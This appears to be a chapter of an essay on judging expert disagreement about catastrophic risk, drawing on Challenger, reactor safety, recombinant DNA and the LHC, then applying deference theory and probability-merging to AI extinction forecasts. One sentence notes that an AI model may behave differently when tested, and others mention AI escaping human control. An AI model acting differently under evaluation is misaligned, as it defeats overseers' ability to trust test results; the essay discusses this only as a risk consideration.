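Engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters for the space shuttle Challenger, warned of disaster before its last launch. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) retells the account that one of them, Roger Boisjoly, and a colleague gave to National Public Radio. Six months before the launch, Boisjoly had warned managers in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order". On the eve of the launch, he and four other engineers argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Thiokol's managers agreed at first and recommended a delay, but they overruled their engineers when one NASA official said he was appalled and another asked whether they wanted him to wait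 until April.

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, he describes asking people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. Working engineers put the odds at around 1 in 100, and management put them at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

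The range safety officer estimated the risk more simply, by counting past failures. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer if the early flights of each new design were left out. He thought great care might bring the failure rate a little below 1 in 100, but probably not down to 1 in 1,000. NASA replied that those rockets carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

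NASA officials also pointed to the shuttle's 24 previous flights, all of which had returned safely. Such a run was almost certain if the risk per flight was 1 in 100,000, as managers estimated, but it still had a 79 percent chance if the risk was 1 in 100, as engineers estimated. The safe flights were therefore less than 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers', which is far too small a difference to support a figure a thousand times lower.

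There had also been a warning sign on those flights. Hot gas had eroded some of the O-rings, which their designers had never intended. One ring had lost a third of the thickness that tests suggested it could lose before failing, and officials said that this left a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam, where the design has failed even though the bridge is still standing.

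NASA flew 135 shuttle missions, and two of them, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, ended in fatal accidents. Scientific American puts the death toll at 14 astronauts. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about 39 percent. With the managers' estimate of the risk, the chance would have been less than one in a million.

The engineers were much closer than the managers, but they too were probably over-optimistic about the early flights. collectSPACE reports that a 2011 NASA study used 30 years of experience to estimate the risk in hindsight at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which was *Challenger*'s final flight. At those odds, NASA had only about a 7 percent chance of getting through the first 24 flights safely. Hamlin (2011) found in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that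 the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The risk fell a lot only after accidents had made those causes obvious.

Everyone in this dispute was an insider, and "trust the engineers" is too simple a lesson because the engineers also disagreed with each other. Feynman collected their estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would fail. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said 1 in 10,000. NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre said 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who consulted for NASA said 1 or 2 in 100. The builders were much more confident than the people who checked the engines. No shuttle was lost to a main engine failure, but 135 flights are too few to show whether Rocketdyne or Marshall was right.

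The public could not read Boisjoly's memo, but anyone could have compared the managers' figure with the record of other rockets. The disagreement among analysts was another reason for doubt, since studies listed in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) had put the risk anywhere from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000. Feynman suggested that the managers may have claimed such confidence to keep government money coming, or may have sincerely believed their figure because they hardly talked to their engineers.

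Richard Feynman found a much better attitude among the people who checked the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested every program as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error as serious. NASA was careful about the shuttle's computers but careless about its seals, so a novice would have learned little from the agency's general reputation.

### Nuclear reactors

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Its studies from 1957 and 1965 described how severe a reactor accident could be, but nobody knew how to calculate the odds of one. One contractor's estimates went as low as 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history written for the nuclear regulator, points out that such a reactor could be expected to run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The commission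 never published the 1965 study. When a senator asked to see it, the commission refused and promised a new one.

Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the commission, was uneasy about the new study. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes him asking, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led about 60 people on the three-year study. They used event trees, which follow what could happen after something breaks, and fault trees, which trace a failure back to the faulty pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. They then estimated a probability for each step and combined the probabilities.

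By the time the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was finished, Congress had split up the Atomic Energy Commission and given its safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which published the study. The study estimated that each reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melting each year. It also estimated that an accident at any of 100 reactors was about as likely to kill 1,000 or more people as a meteorite was to kill that many in an American town. It said these probabilities were uncertain by a factor of five in either direction, and it left society to judge whether the risk was acceptable.

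Critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists attacked the study, and after hearings in Congress the NRC asked seven experts with a wide range of views, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. They found that some of the statistical methods were wrong and that the calculations were so hard to follow that outsiders could not check them properly. They were unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. They also found that the executive summary, the part most people read, had played down the uncertainty and the consequences of an accident.

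In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for that summary. On 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve stuck open, the control panel misled the operators, and they shut off pumps that the reactor needed.

Both sides could claim support from the accident. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks were much more dangerous than engineers had thought, and Three Mile Island was a small leak. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator was paying too little attention to that finding and to human error. But Rasmussen's team had not foreseen that operators would turn off the pumps because they misunderstood their instruments. The team had predicted that a reactor building could contain most of the radioactivity, and at Three Mile Island very little reached the public. Pigford argues in *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford* that the equipment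 performed better than expected. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, of which he was a member, concluded as a whole that the regulator and probably the industry needed fundamental changes, above all in their attitudes.

The longer record fits the study's prediction less well. Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents with melted cores in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 5,000 reactor-years. That is four times the predicted rate, just inside the study's factor-of-five range. Two of the three happened in roughly the first 4,000 reactor-years, when the rate was ten times the prediction. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) puts the count at up to five melted cores, because three reactors melted at Fukushima. Five would put the rate outside the study's range. Either comparison is rough, because the study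 covered only American water-cooled reactors and Chernobyl's was a different design.

Industry analysts had expected the opposite error. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average estimate was probably 12 times too high, but agreed with Lewis that the stated uncertainty was too small, by a factor of 13. When critics and defenders of a number agree that it is much less certain than it looks, a novice can safely accept that point. Laypeople had a chance to hear this before making up their minds, because Lewis explained on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a public television programme, that his group had no reason to think the accident risk was overstated or understated, only that the uncertainty was greatly understated.

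Viewers could also have learned that, according to the NRC's summary of the Lewis findings, the study's staff had evaded or ignored some good objections from their critics. Anderson would count this against the staff as dialogic irrationality.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut genes out of one organism and splice them into another, usually a bacterium. Some feared this might create a germ that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University publicly asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to draw up safety rules. Scientists who met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories took precautions that matched the danger of each experiment. The NIH published its rules on 23 June 1976.

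That same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard University's plan to build a laboratory for the work. Some Harvard scientists promised great benefits and others warned of disaster. After a second hearing in July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The council also decided to set up a review board to consider whether experiments at the second-highest of the four NIH safety levels could harm public health in the city.

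The city manager chose residents for the board instead of specialists. They included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, a scholar of urban development and a physician, none of whom had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day. Reports of the board's size range from seven to nine people. They had two months to finish but took about four, meeting twice a week and hearing both sides. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and 25 hours of deliberation.

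In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* describes a council meeting at which the Harvard biologist and Nobel laureate George Wald still opposed the work. Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted to extend the ban by another 90 days but had to settle for 30. In February the council turned almost all of the board's recommendations into law, and even Vellucci voted for them.

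Biologists have spliced genes for half a century, and no known epidemic has resulted. By 1982 doctors were treating diabetes with human insulin made by engineered bacteria. The scientists who raised the alarm therefore seem to have overestimated the danger. They were insiders asking for limits on their own work, so their warning was probably sincere, and a novice in 1974 had good reason to take it seriously, even though a sincere warning can be wrong. The absence of a known epidemic is weaker evidence against their warning than it seems, because laboratories took precautions when people knew least about the risk.

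The Cambridge board reached a sensible decision on a question that had divided Nobel laureates. The existing data supported the scientists who favoured the research, and the board had many weeks to check claims and recall witnesses. This was important because Cambridge Day says those scientists also argued their case better, and fluency is a poor sign of truth. The board's question was also manageable. It had to decide only whether one kind of experiment could safely go ahead in one city, and under which rules, not whether genetic engineering would be good for humanity.

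### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, built the Large Hadron Collider to smash protons together at almost the speed of light. Before the collider began operating in 2008, some people feared that a collision would create a tiny black hole that could swallow the Earth. Opponents sued in the United States and Europe to stop the project, but failed.

People had similar fears about an earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). One was that it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. Physicists mainly answered that similar collisions have happened in nature for billions of years. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly strike the Moon and the stars without destroying them, often with more energy than any collider can produce. From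 this kind of evidence, physicists calculated that the risk of strange matter from the RHIC was below 2 in a billion per year.

That argument was flawed. The Earth's survival proves little, because no one would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. The absence of past human extinctions proves little for the same reason. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the RHIC started running. They corrected the argument using estimates of when planets formed, and concluded that the risk was below 1 in a trillion per year.

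In 2008, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a more careful study of the new collider. They made three arguments, and anyone claiming that the collider was dangerous would have to show that all three failed. First, there were several reasons to think that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once. Second, a black hole that did not evaporate would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. Third, if black holes did lose their charge, either a black hole would take longer to destroy the Earth than the planet has left, or cosmic rays would already have made black holes that destroyed dense old stars astronomers can still see.

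Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, did not claim that the collider would destroy the world. They objected to how people read very small probabilities in safety reports. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion is really giving the risk if its reasoning is sound. The full risk is:

chance of disaster = (chance if the reasoning is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if the reasoning is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

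Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, one chance in a thousand of disaster. The chance of disaster from a flaw is then one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, so almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the experts have made a mistake.

Serious mistakes are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to the top ones. The RHIC calculation had about 30 steps, so even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3 percent chance of at least one error. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers, who understood nuclear physics as well as anyone alive, had left out the reaction of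 one kind of lithium.

For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. Since a disaster would have killed all 6.5 billion people then alive, its probability had to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given such a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it would be overly bold to assume such a low figure without argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the last word.

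That last figure is hard to estimate, but 0.15 percent may be more generous than it sounds, because most mistakes in a safety argument do not mean the technology is dangerous. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the RHIC argument, for example, the upper limit on the risk went down. Ord and colleagues also accept that several independent arguments can reduce the chance that all are wrong, as the three layers in Giddings and Mangano's study do.

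The argument is much stronger against some of the figures that physicists gave in conversation. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, speaking at Oxford, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a 1. The chance of a simple mistake in the calculation is enormously larger than that, so no human calculation can support such a figure.

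The collider has run for years and the Earth is still here, so the physicists appear to have been right. But this is weak evidence of how small the risk was, since even with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year, the Earth would have had about a 98.5 percent chance of surviving 15 years. The physicists' published argument is better evidence because any physicist could attack it. Laypeople could also see that the physicists had little reason to lie about this danger, since they and their families would have died with everyone else.

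The same formula applies to very low estimates of AI risk. The superforecasters in the XPT put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001 percent, or one in a million. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that their reasoning is badly wrong, and that the risk is 1 percent if it is. The total risk is then about 0.01 percent, a hundred times their estimate. The formula changes an estimate such as 10 percent much less, and correcting a flaw in that estimate could just as easily lower it.

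### Comparing the five cases

| Technology | Who reassured the public | Who warned | What happened | A cue people had at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Industry and the scientists it paid | Outside scientists | The warnings were right | Much of the reassuring research came from one industry-funded laboratory |
| Space Shuttle | NASA's managers | Engineers at NASA and Thiokol | The engineers were much closer, though still too optimistic about early flights | About 1 in 25 earlier rockets had failed |
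| Nuclear reactors | The regulator and industry | Outside critics and the Lewis group | Cores melted more often than predicted, but little radioactivity escaped at Three Mile Island | Both sides' experts said the uncertainty was too small |
| Recombinant DNA | Many of the biologists doing the work | Other biologists, some doing the work themselves | No known epidemic | Scientists had paused their own experiments |
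| Large Hadron Collider | CERN and most physicists | A few outside critics | No disaster | The physicists published several separate arguments and shared the danger |

Knowing whether someone was a builder or an outsider would have been little help in judging who was right in these disputes. Most of Goldman's sources of evidence worked in at least one case and failed in another. Judging people by their interests gave the right answer on lead, but would have led the public to believe the biologists who warned about their own work. Credentials favoured Kehoe on lead and were no help with the shuttle, where both sides worked for the same programme.

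Checking claims against independent evidence worked better than trusting either side. Patterson measured lead, the range safety officer counted past rocket failures, and physicists pointed to the survival of old stars. The most misleading estimates, a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing the shuttle and a contractor's near-zero chance of a reactor accident, came from people with no comparable record to support them.

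The technical studies were wrong by much less than the shuttle's managers were. Benjamin and colleagues compared the risk that analysts could have calculated for new systems with the real risk, which included dangers nobody had yet noticed or taken seriously. The real risk was four to ten times higher for reactors, about five times higher for the shuttle just before *Challenger*, about ten times higher for early Soviet Soyuz rockets, and about three times higher for the American Atlas. The two were almost equal for the Delta rocket, because its engineers had built it from an earlier rocket whose faults they already knew. A novice who reads a careful risk calculation for a new machine might reasonably multiply it by three to ten.

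### Why remembered disputes mislead

These five cases are worth learning from because they are famous and varied, but for the same reason they cannot show how often outsiders are right.

People remember ignored warnings that came true much better than false alarms. Suppose outsiders warned of a danger in 100 disputes and were right in 20. If people remember 15 of those 20 but only 8 of the 80 false alarms, the outsiders will seem to have been right in 15 of 23 cases, or 65 percent, when the true figure is 20 percent. Someone who argues that AI companies must be wrong because the lead industry was wrong is using a sample skewed in this way.

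The bias can also run the other way, because a warning that leads people to take precautions may prevent the disaster and then look foolish. If recombinant DNA had been more dangerous than it was, careful laboratories might still have prevented an epidemic, and the scientists at Asilomar would have received no credit for it. The cues also look clearer in hindsight. Before *Challenger*, Boisjoly's memo was one of the many warnings that a large engineering programme produces.

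### Where AI differs

AI resembles each of these technologies in some way, but the differences matter at least as much. Price points out that expertise was unusually clear in the *Challenger* case, because the engineers who gave the warning worked for the company that had made the boosters. They were also warning about a specific seal at a specific temperature on a specific night, whereas leading AI scientists disagree about systems that nobody has built yet.

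Price adds that NASA had launch officials whose job was to hear the engineers and decide, even though they decided badly. When he wrote in 2023, no institution had that responsibility for AI. AI companies have since let in some outside evaluators, but nobody outside the companies has the authority those officials had. The stakes differ even more, since *Challenger* put seven lives at risk and Price says an AI catastrophe might take eight billion.

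There is also less evidence about AI risk than there was in the earlier cases. The range safety officer had nearly 2,900 flights to study, and reactor engineers had failure records for pumps and valves. Patterson could measure harm that was already under way, and collisions like the ones the physicists planned had long been happening in nature. Nobody has a record of superhuman AI systems escaping control or staying under it. Without such records, nobody has calculated AI risk in as much detail as Rasmussen's team did for reactors, so the rule of multiplying a risk calculation by three to ten is hard to use.

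Unlike an O-ring, an AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested, so a long run of good results could be even weaker evidence of safety than the shuttle's 24 safe flights were.

Recombinant DNA is the closest match to AI in one respect, since in both cases some of the people doing the work raised the alarm. But Berg and his colleagues were mostly university scientists with little money at stake in 1974, and they stopped the experiments they were worried about before they asked anyone for rules. The heads of the AI companies have asked for rules while continuing to train new models. Their warnings may still be correct, but these executives have not yet given the public the same evidence that they believe what they are saying.

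## What should the public do when the experts remain divided?

Neither forecasting scores nor history settles which experts are right about AI catastrophe, and governments have to choose rules for AI before anyone finds out. Members of the public who want an opinion on those rules have to decide how far to defer to experts, and then how to handle expert estimates that differ by a factor of six or eight.

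### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about what listeners should do with their own reasons once they have heard an expert. Joseph Raz developed the pre-emption view for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief. According to Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, an authority's belief gives listeners a reason that replaces their other reasons instead of adding to them. Drivers who stop at a red light because the law requires it treat the law this way. Even if they are in a hurry, they do not weigh the hurry against the law.

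In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey defends the advice view, which holds that listeners should treat an expert's testimony as evidence and weigh it with everything else they know. Jurors do this when they hear experts for both sides and then reach their own verdict.

Raz defends pre-emption mainly on grounds of accuracy. Suppose an expert and a novice separately answer 100 yes-or-no questions. The expert gets 80 right, the novice gets 60 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 44 questions, and the expert will be right on 32 of those. A novice who always adopts the expert's answer gets 80 right. A novice who overrules the expert in a quarter of the disagreements, with no special insight into when the expert is wrong, loses eight correct answers and gains three, for a total of 75.

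Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75 percent of the time and the subject has to guess the next colour. Rats always guess green and are right 75 percent of the time. People guess green only about 75 percent of the time, so they are right about 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Lackey replies that this shows only that novices should usually follow experts. Novices could get the same score by weighing all the evidence and always giving the expert's word enough weight to outweigh everything else. They could do better by following the expert except when the expert is clearly mistaken. In the example above, a novice who could spot five of the expert's errors would get 85 answers right.

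In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann gives a stronger argument for pre-emption, which is that an expert has usually considered the layperson's evidence already. Suppose a novice puts the odds that AI will escape human control at 1 to 9, then reads about the Hugging Face break-in and doubles them to 2 to 9. The novice then hears a warning from Hinton and doubles the odds again, to 4 to 9. If Hinton's warning rests largely on the same break-in, the novice has counted it twice. Grundmann accepts that listeners may keep using evidence the expert probably lacks. For example, a hospital's network administrator may know how old the hospital's computers are when Hinton does not.

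A person who weighs advice can avoid counting evidence twice by asking what each expert's opinion is based on. Grundmann's argument therefore doesn't defeat the advice view, but following that view takes more care than it first appears to. Grundmann's *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026) defends pre-emption at length and argues that deferring to experts is compatible with thinking for oneself.

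### When two authorities contradict each other

The pre-emption view works best with a single authority. A novice who regards both Hinton and LeCun as authorities on AI has two conflicting judgments, each of which is supposed to replace every other reason. Lackey asks what such a person should do. Nobody can believe both, and believing neither seems wrong if one judgment has much better support. But choosing the better-supported judgment requires weighing evidence, which pre-emption was supposed to rule out.

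Zagzebski accepts that degrees of authority matter when authorities compete. She thinks a person can resolve such a conflict only by working out which side they trust most on careful reflection. That may suit religion, her main example, where people commit themselves to a community rather than dividing their loyalty by percentages. It works badly for AI risk, because a novice who trusts Hinton slightly more than LeCun would have to adopt Hinton's whole view, and a small change in trust would switch them to LeCun's.

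The philosopher Arnon Keren, who accepts pre-emption, suggests that a listener who disagrees with an authority can sometimes suspend judgment, because having no belief is better than having a false one. Zagzebski answers that the authority can also judge a question inconclusive, and the listener should then defer to that judgment too. But neither Hinton nor LeCun calls the question of extinction inconclusive. And a government that suspends judgment still has to either let a company train its next model or stop it.

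On the advice view, the novice can weigh both opinions and settle on a probability between them. Considering both also makes it easier to recover from a mistake. Lackey warns that people who rely on one authority stop collecting other evidence, so they have little to go on if they lose faith in that authority. Someone who had relied on Bengio alone during the years when he played down AI risk would have had no warning that he might be wrong.

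Lackey is less convincing about how to choose an adviser. She says that even listeners who cannot tell which expert is more reliable can tell which one explains the subject better, listens well and keeps an open mind. These qualities help people understand a dispute, but an adviser who has them can still be wrong about extinction. Her requirement that experts be able to answer questions is more useful. She describes a cancer doctor who gives a patient a correct diagnosis but cannot explain it, having heard it from a colleague without seeing the test results. AI company employees who report only that colleagues are frightened are in the same position, and those who saw the tests but may not discuss them can't advise people much better.

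### When an expert sounds absurd

Suppose a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. Zagzebski, who invented the case, says the patient may conclude that the doctor is no longer an authority. Lackey objects that the patient can reach this conclusion only by weighing the advice against what they already know about pills. Her objection seems right, because if the advice has replaced all the patient's other reasons about pills, nothing is left to make it look absurd.

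Grundmann's solution is to limit what an expert's judgment replaces. Patients set aside their own medical reasoning but can still use other knowledge, such as never having heard of any doctor prescribing so many pills. He finds that laypeople could use such knowledge to reject six of his eight examples of outrageous expert claims. But he concedes that it could be rational for people in an isolated village with one doctor and no outside information to believe the doctor. He adds that when a life is at stake, one opinion may not be enough to act on.

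The concession is a serious weakness in the pre-emption view. A dishonest expert would benefit if listeners had set aside the reasons that might expose the dishonesty. *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* raises this kind of objection. Treating what experts say as advice is safer because the listener never stops checking.

Still, Grundmann is right that a claim can sound absurd and be true. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a car is hidden behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks a door. The host opens another door with no car behind it and offers the contestant the chance to switch. About 85 percent of people refuse because the two remaining doors seem equally likely to hide the car, but switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds.

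Many people find the idea that AI could kill everyone absurd, and others feel the same about calling AI an ordinary technology. Neither reaction is much evidence. The patient could reject the 4,000 pills because practically every other doctor would, but a novice cannot dismiss either view of AI for that reason, since each is held by some eminent scientists.

### Merging two estimates

A novice who decides to let both sides count needs a way to combine their numbers. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 0.4 percent and the AI experts' was 3 percent. The simplest method is to average them:

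(0.4% + 3%) ÷ 2 = 1.7%

Another method is to convert the probabilities to odds, multiply the odds together and take the square root, which gives their geometric mean:

√(0.00402 × 0.03093) = 0.01114, or a probability of about 1.1%

Each method suits a different explanation of why the experts disagree. Averaging makes sense if one group has the right figure and the novice thinks each group is equally likely to have it. For example, a bag might have a 3 percent chance of containing a snake if it came from one shop and a 0.4 percent chance if it came from another. For someone who thinks the two shops are equally likely, the chance is 1.7 percent.

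The geometric mean makes sense if both groups are estimating the same risk imperfectly, and each is as likely to overstate the odds by some factor as to understate them by that factor. It also gives the same result whether the novice merges the estimates before or after the groups update on new evidence, provided they agree on how strong that evidence is. If both agree that a new incident multiplies the odds of extinction by four, the geometric mean gives about 4.3 percent either way. Simple averaging gives 6.5 percent if the novice merges first and 6.3 percent if the groups update first.

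The methods' results differ much more when the estimates are further apart. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned participants ended at 20 percent and the sceptics at 0.12 percent. The average is about 10 percent, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7 percent.

If the sceptics had said 0.0012 percent, a hundred times less, the average would still be about 10 percent, so it barely reflects how confident they are. The geometric mean would fall to 0.17 percent, and if the sceptics had said zero, it would be zero whatever anyone else thought. The geometric mean therefore gives a lot of influence to whoever makes the most extreme claim. People who give very low estimates often overlook the chance that their reasoning is flawed, so the average seems safer when one group's figure is close to zero. The choice between the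 two methods matters less when the figures are 0.4 and 3 percent.

Both calculations give the groups equal weight. A novice who gives the AI experts twice as much weight would get about 2.1 percent by averaging and 1.5 percent from the odds. Any merged figure also hides the disagreement, so an official who receives only "1.7 percent" cannot tell whether the groups agreed.

### When the disagreement affects what to do

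People can often agree on a precaution without agreeing on the risk. The superforecasters in the XPT put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.1 percent, and the AI experts put it at 12 percent. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk. It is worth taking if:

cost < probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × size of the loss

For the superforecasters, the limit is 0.021 × 0.5, or 1.05 percent of the loss. For the experts, it is 0.12 × 0.5, or 6 percent. If a society valued the loss at 100 trillion dollars (an invented figure), the precaution would be worth up to 1.05 trillion dollars by the superforecasters' estimate and 6 trillion by the experts'.

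| Cost of halving the risk | On the superforecasters' estimate | On the AI experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.05% of the loss | Worth taking | Worth taking |
| Between 1.05% and 6% | Too expensive | Worth taking |
| More than 6% | Too expensive | Too expensive |

The public has to choose between the groups only when a precaution's cost falls in the middle row. Even then, the method of combining their estimates rarely matters. Averaging the two estimates justifies precautions that cost up to about 3.5 percent of the loss, and taking the geometric mean of the odds justifies those that cost up to about 2.6 percent, so the methods disagree only about precautions whose cost is between those figures.

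These limits assume both groups accept that the precaution would halve the risk. If it would remove only a tenth, the limits fall to 0.21 and 1.2 percent. A sceptic who thinks outside evaluators would catch nothing dangerous will not pay anything for them.

Newer forecasts suggest that the speed of AI progress matters nearly as much as the choice of forecaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert on LEAP's panel put the risk of the same kind of catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10 percent if it is rapid. A precaution that halves the risk would then be worth at most 1 percent of the loss in the slow case and 5 percent in the rapid one, close to the limits for the two groups in the XPT. So someone who trusts only the experts could still be unsure about an expensive precaution until it is clearer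 how fast AI is advancing.

The panel's experts and superforecasters disagreed much less about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. The panellists most often expected such events to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Both groups would therefore have reason to support backup controls for power grids and better defences for hospital computers, even at quite a high price, whatever they think about extinction.

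### Where the calculation can go wrong

Precautions have risks of their own. A rule that delays a dangerous model may also delay a useful medicine, or give an advantage to a developer who ignores the rule. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives some idea of the harm slower progress might do. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid.

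On the median expert's forecasts, rapid progress adds eight percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people. That amounts to about 64 million expected deaths by 2100. If slow progress led to an extra 1.15 million deaths from the three diseases every year from 2050 to 2100, the total would be similar, at about 58 million. Someone who thinks the experts overstate the risk of catastrophe sixfold would put the first total at about 11 million and have more reason to worry about the diseases.

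The comparison is crude. It counts a catastrophe at its minimum size and leaves out other benefits of rapid progress, such as longer lives. The median expert thought American life expectancy by 2100 would be ten years higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Many forecasters also doubted that new treatments would quickly reduce deaths from these diseases, because poverty and weak health systems cause so many of them. And a government can choose particular rules that may reduce the danger without moving the world from rapid to slow progress. For example, requiring companies to monitor their models might barely delay medicine.

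Restrictions on AI also harm some people more than others. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension may have had benefits, but the people who lost access had no vote in American elections. If progress is rapid, the median expert expected growth in advanced economies to reach 5 percent a year in 2050, more than double the recent trend, but expected growth in developing economies to stay close to 6 percent. A general slowdown would therefore reduce growth more in rich countries, but many of the people who died for lack of better medical treatment would be poor. A policy that does more good than harm overall can still be unfair to the people it harms, unless governments compensate them.

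Finally, multiplying tiny probabilities by huge losses can justify almost anything. A project that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would save, on average, 8,000 of the roughly eight billion people alive today. If the calculation includes everyone who might ever be born, even a one-in-a-trillion reduction could seem worth an enormous sum. But nobody can measure changes that small, and the project might just as easily raise the risk by the same amount. A sensible rule is to ignore such claims unless there is evidence that the precaution works. This objection hardly applies to the superforecasters' 2.1 percent estimate, which is only slightly less likely than rolling two sixes.

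### How much evidence is enough?

Even a purely scientific claim about AI can involve a judgment about what matters. In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough to accept it, and that this should depend on how bad a mistake would be. They should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

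A formula makes the point more exact. Someone should treat a danger as real when its probability is greater than:

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of missing a real danger)

If missing a real danger and raising a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for acting is a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. If missing the danger is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 5 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. With a 5 percent threshold, the XPT's AI experts would consider the risk of catastrophe high enough to act on, but its superforecasters would not. With a 1 percent threshold, both groups would. When one scientist says there is "no convincing evidence" of catastrophic risk and another says there is plenty, they may have read the same evidence but set different thresholds.

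Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, objected that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do with it. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that scientists who report a probability are accepting the claim that the evidence supports that number.

Heather Douglas gave a more practical answer in 2000. She pointed out that scientists make uncertain choices long before they have a probability to report. In studies of whether dioxins cause cancer, pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as cancer makes a false alarm more likely, while counting them as healthy makes missing a real danger more likely.

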